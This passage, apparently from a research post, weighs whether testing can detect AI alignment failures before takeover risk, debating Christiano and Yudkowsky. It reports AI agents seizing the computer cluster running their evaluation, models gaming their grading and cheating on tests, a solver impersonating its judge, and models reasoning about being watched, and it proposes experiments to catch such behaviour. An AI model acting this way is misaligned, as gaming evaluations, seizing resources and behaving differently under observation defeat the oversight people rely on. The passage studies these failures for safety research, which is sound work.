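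The warning rests on the claim that models are learning to game their grading, and on incidents such as one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles and didn't aim for complete control. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Christiano thinks such events have so far caused "very small-scale harms", but that similar behaviour by very powerful systems might cause irreversible ones. Christiano also expects RLHF to "break down at some point".

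This is partly what Christiano predicted in 2022, because developers did see failures before the critical try. But Yudkowsky's fear about timing also looks more reasonable, because Christiano sees some risk of a takeover within six to twelve months, which leaves little time for experiments. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI research could speed up as mathematics did in October 2026, though AI research is messier and needs more computing power.

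Inferring large harms from small ones would first require a measured trend. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI report, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models game their scoring in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. This is the right sort of evidence, but cheating on a test differs from fooling a person. For item 20, researchers would need to track how often people approve wrong answers as models improve, keeping the kinds of raters, tasks and time limits the same.

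Wen and colleagues took that measurement for a few small models in 2024. Repeating it for each new generation of models would be slow but feasible. Researchers would need about 1,400 verdicts on wrong answers from each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 70% in the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

Extrapolating from experiments also requires a reason to expect the trend to continue. In the earlier example, one plan in a million is a disaster that raters would prefer to any ordinary plan. Suppose researchers have a system repeatedly draw 100 plans and keep the highest-rated one, and experts check 200 of the plans it keeps. They then repeat the test with 1,000 draws. The average value of the harmless plans kept rises from about 2.5 to 3.2, and there is an 80% chance that the experts see no disaster in either test. With a million draws, the system would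 pick a disaster 63% of the time, but extending the trend would predict a value of nearly 5.

Researchers who knew how common the disasters were could have calculated the 63% without running the system. Researchers need to know what produces the trend, because a curve fitted to past averages can miss a rare event. Gao and colleagues' formula did predict results for sixty times as many samples as they had fitted it to. But they used the same reward models throughout, and no new kind of option appeared.

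One commenter on the 2026 reassessment thinks danger stays at zero until capability passes some threshold, and then rises. If capability starts 50 units below the threshold and grows by one unit a month, four years of tests will find nothing wrong. Yudkowsky gives a historical case in item 15. People's desires fitted evolution's "goal" of reproduction well enough for tens of thousands of years, even after the invention of farming, until contraception and other technology arrived in one fast burst. Noosphere89 objects that developers give AI far more frequent and detailed feedback than evolution gave people, and also choose the AI's data. This is a good reason to expect a better fit during training, but a weaker reason to expect that fit to last once the system has options that its feedback never covered.

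### Letting the system look for the errors

Tests with a fixed set of questions can't show how a system uses new options, so the system must be able to create cases that fool its raters. This also reduces the number of checks needed to find rare errors. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that raters prefer to any safe plan. Experts checking random plans would need about three million checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If the system draws 10,000 plans at a time and keeps the one that raters like best, about 1% of the plans it keeps are disasters, and experts need to check only about 300. The system still generates three million plans, but people don't have to read most of them. This works only if the experts can recognise a disaster that ordinary raters miss, and if the system can't carry out its plans during the test.

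The small-scale test with a simulated User2, which Yudkowsky proposes in the strawberry article on Arbital, would go further. The AI would meet new quirks in User2's behaviour, or new ways to reach the button, only after training, so researchers could watch a harmless system go through the change that Yudkowsky expects in a dangerous one.

Suppose User2 mistakes red plastic cones for strawberries in dim light. During training, the AI can only choose objects from a tray. In the test, it can also dim the lights, and it finds a stick long enough to press the button. The researchers would first check that the AI correctly predicts when the button goes down, because it might avoid these tricks only because it hasn't noticed them. If it knows about them and still fetches real fruit, the training method has passed.

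The researchers should also run a version in which User2 makes no mistakes during training. If the AI still switches to plastic cones once it can dim the lights, errors in the labels can't be the cause. Christiano's point that an AI could reuse its model of people even after flawless training would then explain the result better than item 20 does. Testing Noosphere89's proposal would take another version, in which the AI learns about strawberries long before it learns anything about User2.

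Several experiments contain parts of the model, but it is unclear whether anyone has built all of it. Wen and colleagues used real people with predictable limits and models that wrote their own answers. Williams and colleagues gave some simulated users regular weaknesses, which the trained model learned to find. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver began to impersonate the judge, which is close to reaching for the button. Højmark and colleagues changed what trained models believed about their grader, much as Yudkowsky would add a new pattern to User2's behaviour. None of these experiments combined a rater who makes regular mistakes, a label within the model's reach, and new openings that appear only after training.

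The complete version would probably still not satisfy Yudkowsky. In item 14 he expects that training a system not to seize control in a toy setting would produce patches that break inside a superintelligence, and he could say the same about a system that learned to leave the button alone. A pass would be more convincing if someone other than the training method's inventors chose the new openings, since the inventors might prepare the system for the tricks they had thought of.

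A capable model may also realise that it is being tested. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, discusses "metagaming", in which models reason about who is watching them and what the watcher wants. Noosphere89 suggests raising AI systems entirely on synthetic data about a world slightly different from ours, so that they would have no reliable way to tell a test from reality. Developers could plant loopholes in that world, such as software flaws they have already fixed in the real one, and see whether the systems use them.

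However, today's leading models learn from human writing, and much of their value comes from it. A small system trained in a toy world wouldn't learn about tests, but it also wouldn't learn much about people, and on Yudkowsky's account the failure begins when a system understands its raters.
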